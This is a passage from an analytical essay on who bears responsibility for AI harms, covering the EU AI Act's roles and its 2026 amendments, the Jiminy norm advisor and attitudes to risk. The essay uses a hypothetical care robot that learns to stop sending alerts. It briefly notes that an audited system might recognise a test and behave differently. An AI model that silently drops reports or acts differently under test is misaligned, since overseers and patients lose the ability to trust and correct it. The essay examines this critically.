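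The black box would be very useful on the tenth day, but the button would not have helped the woman before then. The button explains the robot's last action, and this robot failed by doing nothing. To ask about a missing alert, she would have to know that the robot should have sent one.

Charisi and colleagues admit that their three groups may be too coarse. They cite an online poll about whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink, in which the answer depended on who owned the robot. *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) also proposes subdividing the groups, for example into those who own a machine and those who lease it. In the woman's case, the users are the care company that leases the robot, the nurse who receives its reports and the woman herself. The company might welcome fewer reports, even though having fewer reports put the woman in hospital.

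In this scheme, regulators help set the requirements and then receive the evidence, but no one examines how well they do either. Charisi and colleagues suggest letting the regulator, the manufacturer or the user decide how much proof is enough, "as appropriate", but do not explain when each would be appropriate. They also hold that a society confident in the ethics of a class of machines should accept some collective responsibility for those ethics. This is a start, but a society cannot easily give an explanation to someone affected by a machine, such as a patient's daughter.

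### Society in the loop

Rahwan's proposal for an algorithmic social contract, which Dignum placed mostly under ethics in design, gives the public and its regulators a more active part. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) adapts the engineering term "human in the loop", which describes an automated process that a person supervises. The person is there to notice and correct mistakes, and to bear the consequences if the system does harm, which gives them a reason to prevent it.

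Rahwan thinks a human supervisor is enough when a system has a narrow purpose that everyone shares, such as landing an aeroplane safely. Software that controls millions of cars needs more, because settings that are safer for passengers may be more dangerous for pedestrians. For such systems he proposes "society in the loop", which he defines as human in the loop plus a social contract. In political philosophy, a social contract is the agreement that makes a government's power legitimate. The algorithmic version requires society to agree on trade-offs between values, such as privacy and security, and on who will benefit and who will bear the burdens.

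A single care robot fits the older human-in-the-loop model, with the nurse as the human. But a manufacturer might ship 30,000 robots with the same default alert sensitivity. A higher sensitivity protects each robot's patient better but takes nurses' time, some of which would have gone to patients without a robot. In Rahwan's view, this makes the default a public matter, rather like a speed limit.

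He expects three difficulties. First, lawyers and ethicists can recognise a moral danger but often cannot describe it precisely enough for an engineer to act on. Second, harm to outsiders is hard to measure. Third, engineers cannot always describe a system's behaviour in terms that ethicists can judge. To address the first, he suggests asking the public, and reports that a survey he helped to build had collected over 30 million decisions about dilemmas for driverless cars. He takes seriously the journalist Walter Lippmann's warning that ordinary people cannot be well informed about every policy question. He answers that experts should supply the facts but cannot decide alone what a society values.

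To check compliance, Rahwan would have professional auditors judge a system by its behaviour. He thinks reading the program is little help, because problems such as discrimination often arise from the combination of program and data. Auditors could feed a system invented cases, but it might recognise the test and behave differently, as Volkswagen's cars did during emissions inspections. Rahwan therefore wants continuous monitoring in real use, perhaps with the help of other programs. The care robot is another reason to monitor systems in use, because it learned its fault after release and would have passed an earlier test without any deception.

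Rahwan's most important addition is to treat some algorithms as sovereign over parts of people's lives, whether or not a government runs them. He also counts "those who govern through algorithms" among the parties whose interests need balancing. A manufacturer that chooses a default for 30,000 homes thus needs some justification for its power, as a government does. The comparison is useful but makes the present arrangements look better than they are. Citizens can vote a government out, but the woman has no such power over the manufacturer and may have no other care company to turn to. Nobody has asked her to agree to anything like a contract about the alerts.

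### Holding every party responsible, including the machine

In *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*, Lima and Cha (2020) ask which parties can bear responsibility after something goes wrong. They cite Dignum's 2019 book for responsible AI, an approach that, as they describe it, holds everyone involved in developing and deploying a system responsible for it. They object that this leaves out the system itself, and they separate three meanings of responsibility to see whether the system could be included.

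| Meaning | What it requires | People and companies | The AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blameworthiness | Moral agency, causing the harm, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing | Doubtful if the system has learned for itself, because they may not have caused or foreseen the harm | Fails, though people may blame it anyway |
| Accountability | A role in bringing about or preventing the event, the capacity to act responsibly and a causal link | Usually possible, but harder with a system that learns | Fails, because it does not understand the consequences of its actions |
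| Liability | A legal decision, which need not depend on moral agency | Already common | Possible if the law made it a legal person with its own assets or insurance |

Different parties can be responsible for the same event in different senses. One of Uber's autonomous cars was the first to kill a pedestrian. According to Lima and Cha, the safety operator in the car was mainly to blame, while Uber took on the liability. In the care-robot case, the nurse might deserve some blame for dismissing reports without reading them, while the care company compensates the woman.

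The case for adding the AI is weaker than Lima and Cha's criticism of responsible AI suggests. On their own analysis, the AI fails two of the three tests. It could pass the third only if somebody, presumably the manufacturer, gave it money. The woman's compensation would then still come from the manufacturer, but indirectly, and the robot's fund might be too small. Dignum saw no need to make AI systems legal persons, because the companies behind them already are. Lima and Cha reply that making companies pay may discourage innovation in the long run, and that the public wants to hold AI liable. But they also report that people want this even though they know AI does not meet the preconditions for punishment, so the public's wish is a poor guide to the law. They concede that their proposal would not solve every problem.

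Lima and Cha still do not include regulators among the responsible parties. They discuss the law and the general public only as assigning responsibility to others. *Responsible AI Implementation* (2022) does include policymakers, along with communities and end users, in a framework where every stakeholder shares responsibility from the first business plan to deployment. Its list is unfairly broad. For example, it makes end users partly responsible for ensuring that people can understand and justify an AI system's decisions. The woman could complain that she does not understand the robot, but she could hardly do anything to make it understandable.

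### AI as a service

A company that sells AI as a service keeps the model on its own computers, and customers send it data and receive results. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Service*, Cobbe and Singh (2021) argue that these companies hold significant power because so many applications depend on the infrastructure they control. They examine the companies' position under EU law on two matters.

Data protection law puts the main duties on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data. If the robot sends recordings of the woman's voice to the model supplier, several firms handle them, and someone has to work out which are controllers. A supplier that only follows the manufacturer's instructions has a good argument that it is not one. That argument is much weaker if the supplier also uses the recordings to improve its model, because it has then chosen a purpose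 of its own. Another legal question is whether the law protects a supplier from liability when a customer uses the service illegally, as the care company would if it used the model to spy on its nurses.

Running a service also differs morally from selling a finished product, because the provider keeps making decisions. The designer of the tablet box with the noon alarm finished the job years ago, but a model supplier can change its model while the robot is in use. The robot may then judge the woman's silence differently, although nobody at the manufacturer or the care company has changed anything. The supplier may not even know that the robot exists. That would excuse much in a designer who had no way to find out, but it excuses less in a company that receives the robot's data every morning.

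How much a supplier can do about harms depends on how it releases its model, and the Ada Lovelace Institute advises policymakers to consider this when they decide who should deal with them. A supplier that hosts its model can warn customers, reverse a bad update or cut off a customer who misuses it. A supplier that has published its model for anyone to download can do little about the copies, so more of the duty has to fall on the firms that build products with them.

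Care companies and public services are service providers too, and they make some of the largest decisions. In *Super-intelligent society for the silver segment: Ethics in design*, Leikas, Rousi and colleagues (2024) study digital services for older people. They want designers to consider how technology, service providers, older people and society affect each other. Finland was aiming to make half of its basic services available remotely by 2025, although at least 39% of Finns needed frequent help with the internet or digital devices. Leikas and colleagues argue that when a service moves online, older people lose some company and a person they could ask, who could understand their situation and improvise.

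They also doubt that informed consent resolves much, because even the organisation that collects health data may not know every way the data will later be used. The woman might have signed a form allowing the robot to record her medication, but she probably did not think she was agreeing to see the nurse less often. The care company decided to reduce the nurse's visits, and it could be criticised for that even if the robot had worked perfectly.

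The list of people involved in an AI system can be extended almost without limit. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. They class these people as secondary stakeholders because they broadly influence AI and are influenced by it, but have no direct contract with a system. They describe meaningful participation as a ladder, on which people must first be informed, then able to consent or refuse, and finally able to shape the result. Someone whose posts in a heart patients' forum helped to train the robot's model is on none of these rungs. Such people have a fair complaint about how companies took their words, but they made no decision about the robot. When asking who did wrong in the woman's case, it is more useful to include only those whose decisions affected her care.

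### Regulation as a method and regulators as agents

Dignum's levels already contained regulation, and her codes of conduct covered users as well as developers. In her levels, regulation is a method for getting better behaviour from those who make and use AI, and people judge it much as they would judge a testing procedure, by whether it works. The extension also treats the regulator as an agent, a body of people who make decisions and can make them carelessly or unfairly.

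Suppose the authority licensed the care robot after a six-week trial in which the robot reported every missed dose. Someone who sees regulation as a method would conclude that six weeks is too short for a robot that keeps learning, and recommend nine months. Someone who sees the authority as an agent would also ask what its officials knew. They may have followed the best advice available in a new field. Or an engineer may have warned them that the robot would keep learning, and they may have granted the licence anyway because a minister wanted to announce a solution to the shortage of carers. A longer trial would fix the rule in both cases, but in the second case the same officials would apply the new rule under the same pressure.

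The distinction also applies to service providers. Under ethics for design, a certificate might require the care company to train its night staff, and an inspector could check that it had. The company could pass this inspection even if it had assigned one nurse so many patients that she dismissed reports without reading them. A code of conduct for developers and users would probably not cover that staffing decision.

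Dignum named legislators and governments among those with responsibilities, but her levels have no place for judging how they carried out those responsibilities. Extending ethics for design to cover codes of conduct for officials might help, but the authority would often be enforcing the code it was supposed to obey, so another body would have to examine the authority's conduct.

A more serious objection is that a longer list of responsible parties makes it easier for each to blame the others. Dignum's colleagues had already encountered this problem with a shorter list. The extension is an improvement only if it identifies a decision or duty for every party it adds. The woman's family can't pursue a general claim that the regulator shares responsibility, but officials can admit, deny or explain a specific claim that the authority licensed a learning robot without testing whether its behaviour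 changed.

Winfield and colleagues suggest two specific duties for machines that reason about ethics. First, a panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of civil society should scrutinise the ethical rules, or the cases from which the machine learns them. Second, people should review every ethical decision the machine makes during a probationary period. This review would probably have caught the care robot's fault, as long as the probation lasted longer than the months it took the robot to fall silent. It is unclear when probation should end for a robot that never stops learning.

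### Roles under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, assigns legal duties to the parties involved with an AI system. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that it covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors. Readers familiar with the ethical literature may misread these terms, because the Act's "provider" is usually the company that developed the system. A care company that provides a robot as a service is normally a "deployer".

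The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. The table shows each role as the EU defined it in 2024 and the party that would fill it in the care-robot case.

| Role | Who has it | Main duties for a high-risk system | Care robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name | Manage risks, test and document the system, make human oversight possible, monitor it after sale | Manufacturer |
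| Importer | An EU firm that brings in a system under the name of a company outside the EU | Check that the provider has completed the required assessment and documents | A wholesaler, if the manufacturer is foreign |
| Distributor | Any other firm in the supply chain that makes the system available | Check that the system has the required marking and instructions | A dealer in care equipment |
| Deployer | Whoever uses the system under its own authority, except for personal purposes | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs | Care company |
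| Authority | National market surveillance authorities and the European Commission's AI Office | Investigate, order corrections and impose fines | Depends on who made the model |

The woman has no duties, since she uses the robot only for personal purposes. This is more sensible than making her partly responsible for the robot's explainability. The model supplier is not in the table because the Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose models, who must give technical information to the firms that build on them. The manufacturer of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its components must also agree in writing on what information and help the suppliers will give. The model supplier would at least learn from such an agreement that the robot exists.

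The public authority that licensed the robot is harder to place in the Act, because the Act does not set up a general licensing system. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, either the provider or an independent organisation known as a notified body assesses it. A licence for use in private homes would have to come from another law, such as a country's rules on home care.

A company's role can change. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer, importer or distributor becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, if it does any of the following:

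- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification to the system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The care company would become a provider if it sold the service as "our own robot nurse" with its logo on the machine, unless a contract divided the duties differently. It might also become one if it bought a gadget sold as a vitamin reminder and used it to monitor heart patients. This is a good rule because it puts the duty on whoever made the decision that created the danger. The original maker would no longer be the provider of that system, but would normally have to cooperate with the new one.

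The robot's learned silence is harder to classify. Under the Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or purpose. Changes that a learning system makes do not count if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. If the manufacturer documented that the robot would adapt its reports to the nurse's responses, the manufacturer remains the provider and is responsible for that plan. If it never considered the possibility, a lawyer could argue that the care company's nurse modified the robot by dismissing its reports. This argument would benefit a manufacturer that had given little thought to learning, but it would be weak because the nurse did not know she was changing anything.

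### The duties that apply in December 2026

Most of the duties in the table do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples of these areas. The duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law will apply from 2 August 2028.

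The later date applies to the care robot, but the rules depend on what kind of product it is. If it is a medical device that requires an independent assessment, and its AI is a safety component, the AI is high-risk and the full duties will apply in August 2028. If the robot is only a machine, the amendments take it out of the full high-risk regime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online guide to the changes, explains that the Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the EU's rules on machinery, also by August 2028. The protection should be similar, but the woman's family would have to look for it in a different law.

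The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, but not if it only assists the user or adds convenience. This gives the manufacturer a reason to describe the missed-dose alert as a convenient extra. But Orrick points out that a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health. The alert should therefore still count, because nurses rely on it to catch missed doses.

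Several other duties do apply in December 2026:

- Bans on certain practices have applied since 2025. The July 2026 amendments added bans on AI systems that create sexual abuse material involving children or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, and these bans took effect on 2 December 2026.
- Transparency duties under Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses. If the robot talks to the woman, its manufacturer must make sure she knows that she is dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
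- Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

The new bans divide responsibility for one wrong between two roles. A provider breaks them by selling a system meant to produce such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system for that purpose. If the system produces such an image by accident, the deployer has not broken the bans, even if the provider neglected the safeguards. Each party is therefore answerable for what it can control, which was Matthias's condition for just blame.

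The literacy duty comes closest to addressing the cause of the woman's accident, though it looks minor. A nurse who understood that dismissing reports taught the robot to stop sending them would probably have dismissed fewer. Until July 2026, the Act required companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The amended version requires only measures that support its development. The European Union explains that a stringent duty did not suit every company and was a burden on small ones. That concern is reasonable for a bakery with a chatbot, but the old duty was better for a care company whose staff supervise a robot that handles heart tablets. An hour's training on how the robot learns would not have been a great burden.

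Regulators would also divide supervision of the robot. The AI Office has exclusive authority over most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group made both. The woman's robot runs on another firm's model, so a national authority would supervise the robot and the care company, while the Commission would supervise the model. If an update to the model caused the silence, neither could investigate the whole case alone.

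The delay is an example of a regulator acting as an agent. The European Union says it eased the burden on companies mainly because the technical standards were late, as were member states' arrangements for governing and assessing high-risk systems. It would have been unfair to penalise manufacturers for missing standards that nobody had finished. But the standards bodies and governments were late, and patients will wait longer for protection as a result. A company that missed a safety deadline could not normally give itself another year or more. Whether the decision was right depends partly on what else the EU could have done. For example, it could have applied the simpler duties on time, since a care company does not need a European technical standard to have someone read a log.

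The amendments place a small duty of explanation on the regulator. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system under its exclusive supervision, the Office must within four months either announce that it will act or explain why it will not.

### Revising Moor's types for the Act

A 2025 proposal would adapt Moor's four kinds of ethical agent to this legal setting. It keeps his types but adds three factors on which a regulator would assess a system: its complexity, autonomy and predictability. Each factor is linked to duties under the Act. Greater complexity calls for more risk management, greater autonomy for more human oversight, and lower predictability for better records and explanations. The proposal also considers the context in which people use a system, since accountability may move from developers to deployers once the system is in use.

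The added factors capture changes in a machine's predictability, which Moor's types miss. When the care robot was delivered, it followed a rule about reporting missed doses. Six months later, it followed a rule it had learned from the nurse. Moor might well have called it an implicit ethical agent both times, but the care company needed to know that it had become much less predictable.

The proposal has two weaknesses as a way of applying the Act. It leaves to further research how unpredictable or autonomous a system must be before a duty begins. It also fits the Act's categories poorly, because these depend mainly on the product a system belongs to and the purpose it serves. A simple, predictable program can be high-risk if it controls a medical device, while a far less predictable one that writes birthday poems is not. An authority therefore could not use the three factors to decide which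 rules apply to a robot, but it could use them to decide which robots to inspect first. A robot that rewrites its own reporting rule in a patient's home should be among the first.

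## Whose values and whose risks the machine should carry

The woman, the care company, the manufacturer and the licensing authority may each want the robot to do something different about the same missed tablet. These parties matter after an accident, when someone has to answer for it, and also during design, when someone has to decide whose wishes the robot will follow. That decision can change what the robot should do even when all the parties agree on which outcomes are good.

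### Turning each party's views into norms

Beishui Liao, Pere Pardo, Marija Slavkovik and Leendert van der Torre designed a program that combines the moral views of several parties, and published the full design in 2023 in *The Jiminy Advisor*. They wanted to avoid both having the parties vote and letting the law, the manufacturer or the user win every time.

The parties cannot be on call whenever a machine has to act, so each supplies a set of norms in advance. A norm can be of three kinds:

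- A constitutive norm classifies a fact. For example, the care company might specify that a missed heart tablet counts as a medical incident.
- A regulative norm creates a duty. The authority might require the robot to tell a nurse about any medical incident.
- A permissive norm makes an exception. The woman's doctor might allow the robot to stay silent on days when she is in hospital.

The program builds an argument by starting from an observed fact and applying norms until it reaches a conclusion. One argument attacks another if its conclusion is contrary to the other's conclusion or to a step leading to it. It defeats the other argument if it ranks at least as high as the conclusion or step it attacks. Observed facts rank above classifications, which rank above duties, since a duty to take a tablet is no evidence that anyone has taken it. Permissions also outrank duties, because they express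 exceptions. Two duties rank equally, so they defeat each other if each is contrary to the other.

The program then uses a method called formal argumentation to look for the largest sets of arguments that can be accepted together. No argument in such a set defeats another, and if an outside argument defeats a member, some member defeats that outside argument. If the program finds sets with conflicting duties, it has found a moral dilemma.

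### The smart speaker

The example that runs through the paper is a smart speaker that overhears evidence of a serious danger to society. Its manufacturer is registered in Norway. Three parties supply norms:

| Party | Norms |
|---|---|
| The law | The device must comply with the law. A company doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. |
| The household | A device that collects data must protect its users' privacy. A device that learns of a serious danger must report it. |
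| The manufacturer | A device that learns of a serious danger must collect data without asking permission. Being registered in Norway counts as doing business there. |

The program first evaluates each party's arguments separately. The household has two conflicting duties, and its argument for privacy defeats its argument for reporting. This leaves three recommendations: compliance from the law, privacy from the household, and data collection from the manufacturer. The designers treat each as incompatible with the other two. The program has three ways to resolve such a dilemma and tries them in order.

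| Method | Duties that can stand together afterwards |
|---|---|
| Compare all the parties' arguments | Collect data and report the danger; *or* protect privacy |
| Merge the parties' norms, so that one argument can use norms from several parties | Comply with the law, report and comply with the GDPR; *or* collect data and report; *or* protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
| Apply rules of precedence between the parties | Comply with the law, report and comply with the GDPR |

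Comparing the arguments eliminates the law's only argument. The designers listed collecting data without permission as contrary to complying with the law, but did not list the reverse, so the manufacturer's argument defeats the law's, which cannot defeat it in return. This strange result comes entirely from the list of contraries, which all the parties have to share.

Merging the norms makes the dilemma worse. The manufacturer's norm that registration counts as doing business combines with the law's norm about businesses to produce a duty to comply with the GDPR. This duty conflicts with collecting data without permission, and the program now has three options instead of two. Merging can also help. In a variation, the designers replace the GDPR norm with a legal permission not to protect privacy, and the merged norms leave one recommendation, which is to comply with the law and report the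 danger.

In the original example, the rules of precedence have to settle the matter. They put the law above the manufacturer if the device collects data. They put the law above the household if the device has found a danger, and below it otherwise. The speaker has collected data and found a danger, so it reports what it heard.

This may surprise the household, which supplied both the duty to protect privacy and the duty to report. When the program applied only the household's norms, privacy took priority. Neither of the legal norms in the example requires anyone to report a danger. The speaker reports because the law's general argument for compliance now defeats the argument for privacy, which was the only thing preventing a report. A rule about which party ranks higher has reversed the household's own choice between its two duties.

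The household could at least find out how this happened, because the program can show which norms led to a recommendation, which arguments they defeated and which rule of precedence it used. If the care robot had such an advisor, the woman's daughter might learn that it stayed silent because someone had ranked the care company's norm about unnecessary reports above her mother's norm about her heart.

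### Who writes the rules of precedence

The designers assume that someone has already supplied these rules, and note only that their source depends on the field of use. They do include a safeguard that stops a party from gaining priority through a self-serving description of the facts. Suppose a rule puts the care company first in scheduling matters, and the company classifies a missed tablet as a scheduling matter. If the authority's classification of it as a medical incident defeats the company's, the company cannot defend its classification by appealing to the priority it would have gained. The safeguard does not stop a party from writing the priority rule itself.

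Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) gave a partial answer in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, an earlier version that ranked values rather than parties. In its example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The parents want to deal with it themselves, the manufacturer prefers not to report its customers, and the law requires a call to the police. When legality is ranked highest, one standard way of comparing sets of values selects the call to the police, while another produces a tie. The outcome therefore depends on how the sets are compared as well as on the ranking.

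Liao and colleagues expected certification authorities to provide the ranking when they approve a system for sale, and thought users could set it if the system was not critical. This is sensible for a thermostat, but for the care robot it would let the licensing authority write the rules that rank the parties with norms while being one of those parties, and nothing in the design prevents this.

They also recognised that the order in which parties submit their norms can be unfair, because the last party can read everyone else's norms and write its own to defeat them. They worried that users would gain this advantage, but a manufacturer that can revise its norms with every software update seems more likely to have it.

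### Objections to the advisor

The advisor works only in situations that some party has foreseen. Even so, a short summary of *The Jiminy Advisor* argues against settling each dilemma before the robot goes on sale, because the parties can change during the robot's life. The care company might lose its contract, or the woman might move in with her daughter. With separate sets of norms, someone can remove one party and add another without redesigning the robot, and everyone can still see who supported which decision.

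This is a good reply, and the advisor might have prevented the accident, because its designers allow it to act as a governor that blocks any action it has not recommended. If one party had supplied a norm that the robot must report missed heart tablets, and no stronger argument had defeated it, the robot could not have learned to avoid reporting them. But if nobody had written a norm about weight loss or a cold flat, the advisor would not have helped with either.

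The rules of precedence can also leave several options. In that case, the designers suggest either letting the machine choose freely or giving it the duties from a group of options that do not conflict, but they do not say how to choose that group. The design can also be slow, because the number of possible sets of arguments can grow exponentially at each stage. A self-driving car might have to stop at an early stage and act on a poorer recommendation, though a robot that has noticed a missed tablet has more time.

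Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis that van der Torre supervised, adds the objection that manufacturers have a reason to disclose as little as possible. Everyone can see the parties' norms, so a manufacturer may have to reveal how its product works or what it has agreed with other firms, and its opponents can use this against it. Alcaraz also argues that it is unrealistic to expect the advisor to work out in advance which actions are legitimate when their results are uncertain.

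His own system judges what a machine has done. As the machine learns by trial and error, the system uses the parties' arguments to determine whether each result violated a norm, and the machine learns to predict violations separately from rewards. In one example, the norm forbids stopping on the road. A taxi company's model includes an exception for taxis, and the police's model removes that exception if there is a parking space nearby. This approach suits an uncertain world better, but the machine has to break norms to learn from violations, so the care robot would have to learn in a simulated flat.

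Alcaraz's system still leaves open who ranks the parties. If the arguments about a norm are tied, the system uses a fixed order of preference among the parties, whereas the original rules at least varied with the situation. If the tie remains, the norm does not apply. This is the wrong default for a norm that protects a patient, because a party could escape the norm just by keeping the argument undecided.

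### Standing in for one person or for thousands

The Jiminy advisor deals with one situation at a time, but a manufacturer or regulator in effect always deals with many. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) starts from the idea that a machine without moral responsibility of its own acts as a moral proxy, choosing on behalf of some person or organisation. The moral proxy problem is that it is often unclear which person or organisation the machine is choosing for.

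Thoma distinguishes two kinds of agent whose values and attitudes to risk the machine might carry. A low-level agent is someone who would otherwise have faced the individual choice, such as a driver or a nurse. A high-level agent can control many such choices at once, such as a designer, distributor or regulator. Thoma's main claim is that the two agents can reasonably want different machines even if they value exactly the same things, because they should treat risk differently.

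In one of Thoma's cases, a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, and has an even chance of saving three people or nobody at the second. The expected number saved is higher at the second, at 1.5, but Thoma thinks many people would choose the certain rescue, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. Always choosing it looks unreasonable, though, as a policy for a hundred independent choices of this kind. Always gambling would save 150 people on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than the 100 saved by the cautious policy.

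Her other case concerns a self-driving car. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing a person stumbling at the roadside. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. A driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 independent cases, though, staying in lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes kills about 200.

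Engineers usually build a machine to maximise the expected value of its goals, which makes it neutral about risk. Thoma points out that this tacitly favours the high-level agent. A manufacturer that follows standard practice has therefore chosen whom its robot acts for, perhaps without realising it.

### The nurse or the specialist

In a constructed example of the mathematics, the woman feels unwell and the care robot has two options. Option A is to call the nurse on duty, who will certainly do her 1 unit of good. Option B is to try to book a heart specialist, who would do her 2.4 units of good but has only an even chance of being free. If the specialist is busy, the nurse will have left by then and the woman will get no help.

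The expected benefit of B is half of 2.4, or 1.2 units, which is more than the 1 unit A offers. But suppose the woman is averse to risk, and her utility is the square root of the benefit. Then A has a utility of √1 = 1, and B has an expected utility of ½ × √2.4, or about 0.77, so she prefers A. She would choose any certain benefit above 0.6 units over B.

The provider has to choose one setting for 10,000 homes. If the specialists' diaries are independent, B gives 12,000 units in total on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far a result typically falls from its average, is 1.2 units for one home and 1.2 × √10,000 = 120 units for the total. Option A gives exactly 10,000 units. B would do worse only if it fell more than 16 standard deviations below its average, which will practically never happen. Even a provider that applied the woman's square-root formula to the total would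 choose B, because B would score about 109.5 and A would score 100.

Now suppose that every home uses the same booking service, which either works for everyone or fails for everyone. B still gives 12,000 units on average, but the outcome is either 24,000 units or nothing, with even odds.

| Who chooses | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman, by square-root utility | 1 | About 0.77 | A |
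| The provider, 10,000 independent cases | 10,000 units | 12,000 units on average, standard deviation 120 | B |
| The provider, all cases succeeding or failing together | 10,000 units | 12,000 units on average, standard deviation 12,000 | B only if the provider tolerates a large risk |

A provider that cares only about averages will still choose B, but it can no longer say that B is practically certain to do more good. That near-certainty had made caution look unreasonable. With the square-root formula, the provider now prefers A by 100 to about 77.5, the same ratio as for the woman.

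Even a weak correlation between cases is enough for this to matter. If the correlation between any two homes is only 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 120 to about 1,200, and a total of 10,000 units is less than two standard deviations below the average. This does not refute Thoma, who states that her cases are independent. But that assumption is a poor fit for robots that share a model, an update and a booking service. A provider should have to show that its customers' bad outcomes will not coincide before it uses their large number to justify a gamble.

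The square root might mean that the woman benefits less from each extra unit than from the one before. In that case, a provider that cares about its customers should add up their utilities instead of their units. The totals are then 10,000 for A and about 7,750 for B, so the provider agrees with her. They still disagree only if every unit is equally valuable and she dislikes the gamble itself. Thoma's example of lives saved avoids this complication, since the third life is worth as much as the first.

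Even then, the provider's total doesn't show who receives what. Under B, about 5,000 people who could each have had a nurse get nothing, and specialist care for other people does little to make up for that. Thoma sets aside the fair distribution of risk to isolate the problem of attitudes to risk, but a provider choosing a setting for real patients has to consider both.

### Objections and replies

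Users and providers would often agree after talking it through if the machines affected one another. Drivers, for example, might all accept a common setting that prevents traffic jams, because each of them gains from it. But the woman gains nothing from 9,999 other people's gambles, so she has no such reason to accept the provider's setting.

Another objection is that individual users, too, face some choices many times. If the woman chose between A and B every day for a year, with independent results, B would give her 438 units on average against 365 from A, and would do worse in fewer than one such year in a thousand. Thoma accepts this and limits her argument to choices that are rare and serious for the individual. A robot could therefore take risks when choosing which brand of vitamins to order, while remaining cautious in decisions about the woman's heart.

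For these rare choices, Thoma sees serious drawbacks either way. If the machine stands in for the user, the overall result will almost certainly be worse, and it seems unfair to hold designers responsible for deaths they could have prevented with a different setting. If it stands in for the designer or regulator, companies and governments gain control over choices that individuals used to make, and users have to live with decisions they would have rejected. She therefore doubts that users and designers can easily share responsibility for the same choice, since a setting that one can justify may be indefensible to the other.

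Thoma finds some support for the user's side in liberal neutrality, the principle that powerful institutions should not impose one view where reasonable people disagree. The manufacturer could let each user choose a level of risk. If it does not know a user's attitude to risk, it could adopt the most cautious reasonable one, a rule the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended for choices on behalf of others.

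In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, research funded by OpenAI, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) consider which attitude to risk a machine should have. They cite experiments in which between 56% and 81% of participants were averse to risk, so a risk-neutral machine will often differ from its user in its attitude to risk. They also report three views that Thoma distinguished in 2023. On the deferential view, the machine should adopt the attitude of the person it acts for. On the required view, an external standard determines the right attitude. On the permissive view, the machine may have any reasonable attitude, including its developer's.

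Clatterbuck and colleagues think the answer depends on the machine's role. A representative, such as an assistant that writes emails in its user's name, should take risks as the user would. They are less sure that this applies to a tool people use only for its results. The care robot has both roles, because it dispenses tablets like a tool but represents the woman when it tells a nurse how she is. The manufacturer could reasonably fix how the robot checks a dose and let the woman influence how soon it calls for help.

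Deference also has limits. Clatterbuck and colleagues would not let a self-driving car copy a reckless driver. They also note that people can have conflicting attitudes. For example, a saver who plays safe with every investment is very likely to retire with much less money. Attitudes are also hard to measure, because different methods give inconsistent results for the same person. A manufacturer would therefore not learn much about how the woman feels about her heart by asking her a few questions about imaginary lotteries.

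Much also depends on why she values caution. They imagine a financial adviser who secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. The client has lost nothing of value if caution was only a way of getting money, but if the client valued security itself, the adviser has taken that security away even though the bet paid off. An old woman who lives alone may well value knowing that a nurse will come. If she does, a robot that gambles on getting the specialist harms her a little even when the specialist is free.

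Thoma's problem also affects the Jiminy advisor. She notes that parties negotiating over a machine must first settle whether they are discussing one choice or many. The advisor's norms describe a single situation and contain no probabilities. The provider could submit a norm favouring the specialist, and the woman could submit one favouring the nurse. If no other norm broke the tie, a rule of precedence would have to. Whoever wrote that rule would have decided whether to treat the woman's illness as her own emergency or as one of 10,000 similar cases, even though the rule would only rank the parties.

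## Which parties can be examined and made to answer

If someone ranked the care company's norm above the norm about the woman's heart, her daughter will want to know who did it and why, and to have it changed. She may get one of these without the others. A robot may record all its reasons but have nothing to lose, while a ministry with plenty to lose may keep its reasons confidential.

### Reading a machine's reasons

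Engineers have worked mostly on scrutability, Dennis and Fisher's term for the ability to understand how a system reached a decision. They expect people to tolerate a satnav that picks strange routes without explanation, but not a system that violates their privacy and can't explain why.

People can examine a robot's decisions by reading the design documents that set out its ethical rules, asking the robot to justify a decision afterwards, or reconstructing the decision from a record once something has gone wrong. The documents are the easiest to read, but they describe the robot as it was originally built. They would have shown the daughter a rule about missed doses that the robot had stopped following months earlier. The robot's explanation would be up to date but might be false. A record is better evidence than either, if somebody decided in advance what to keep.

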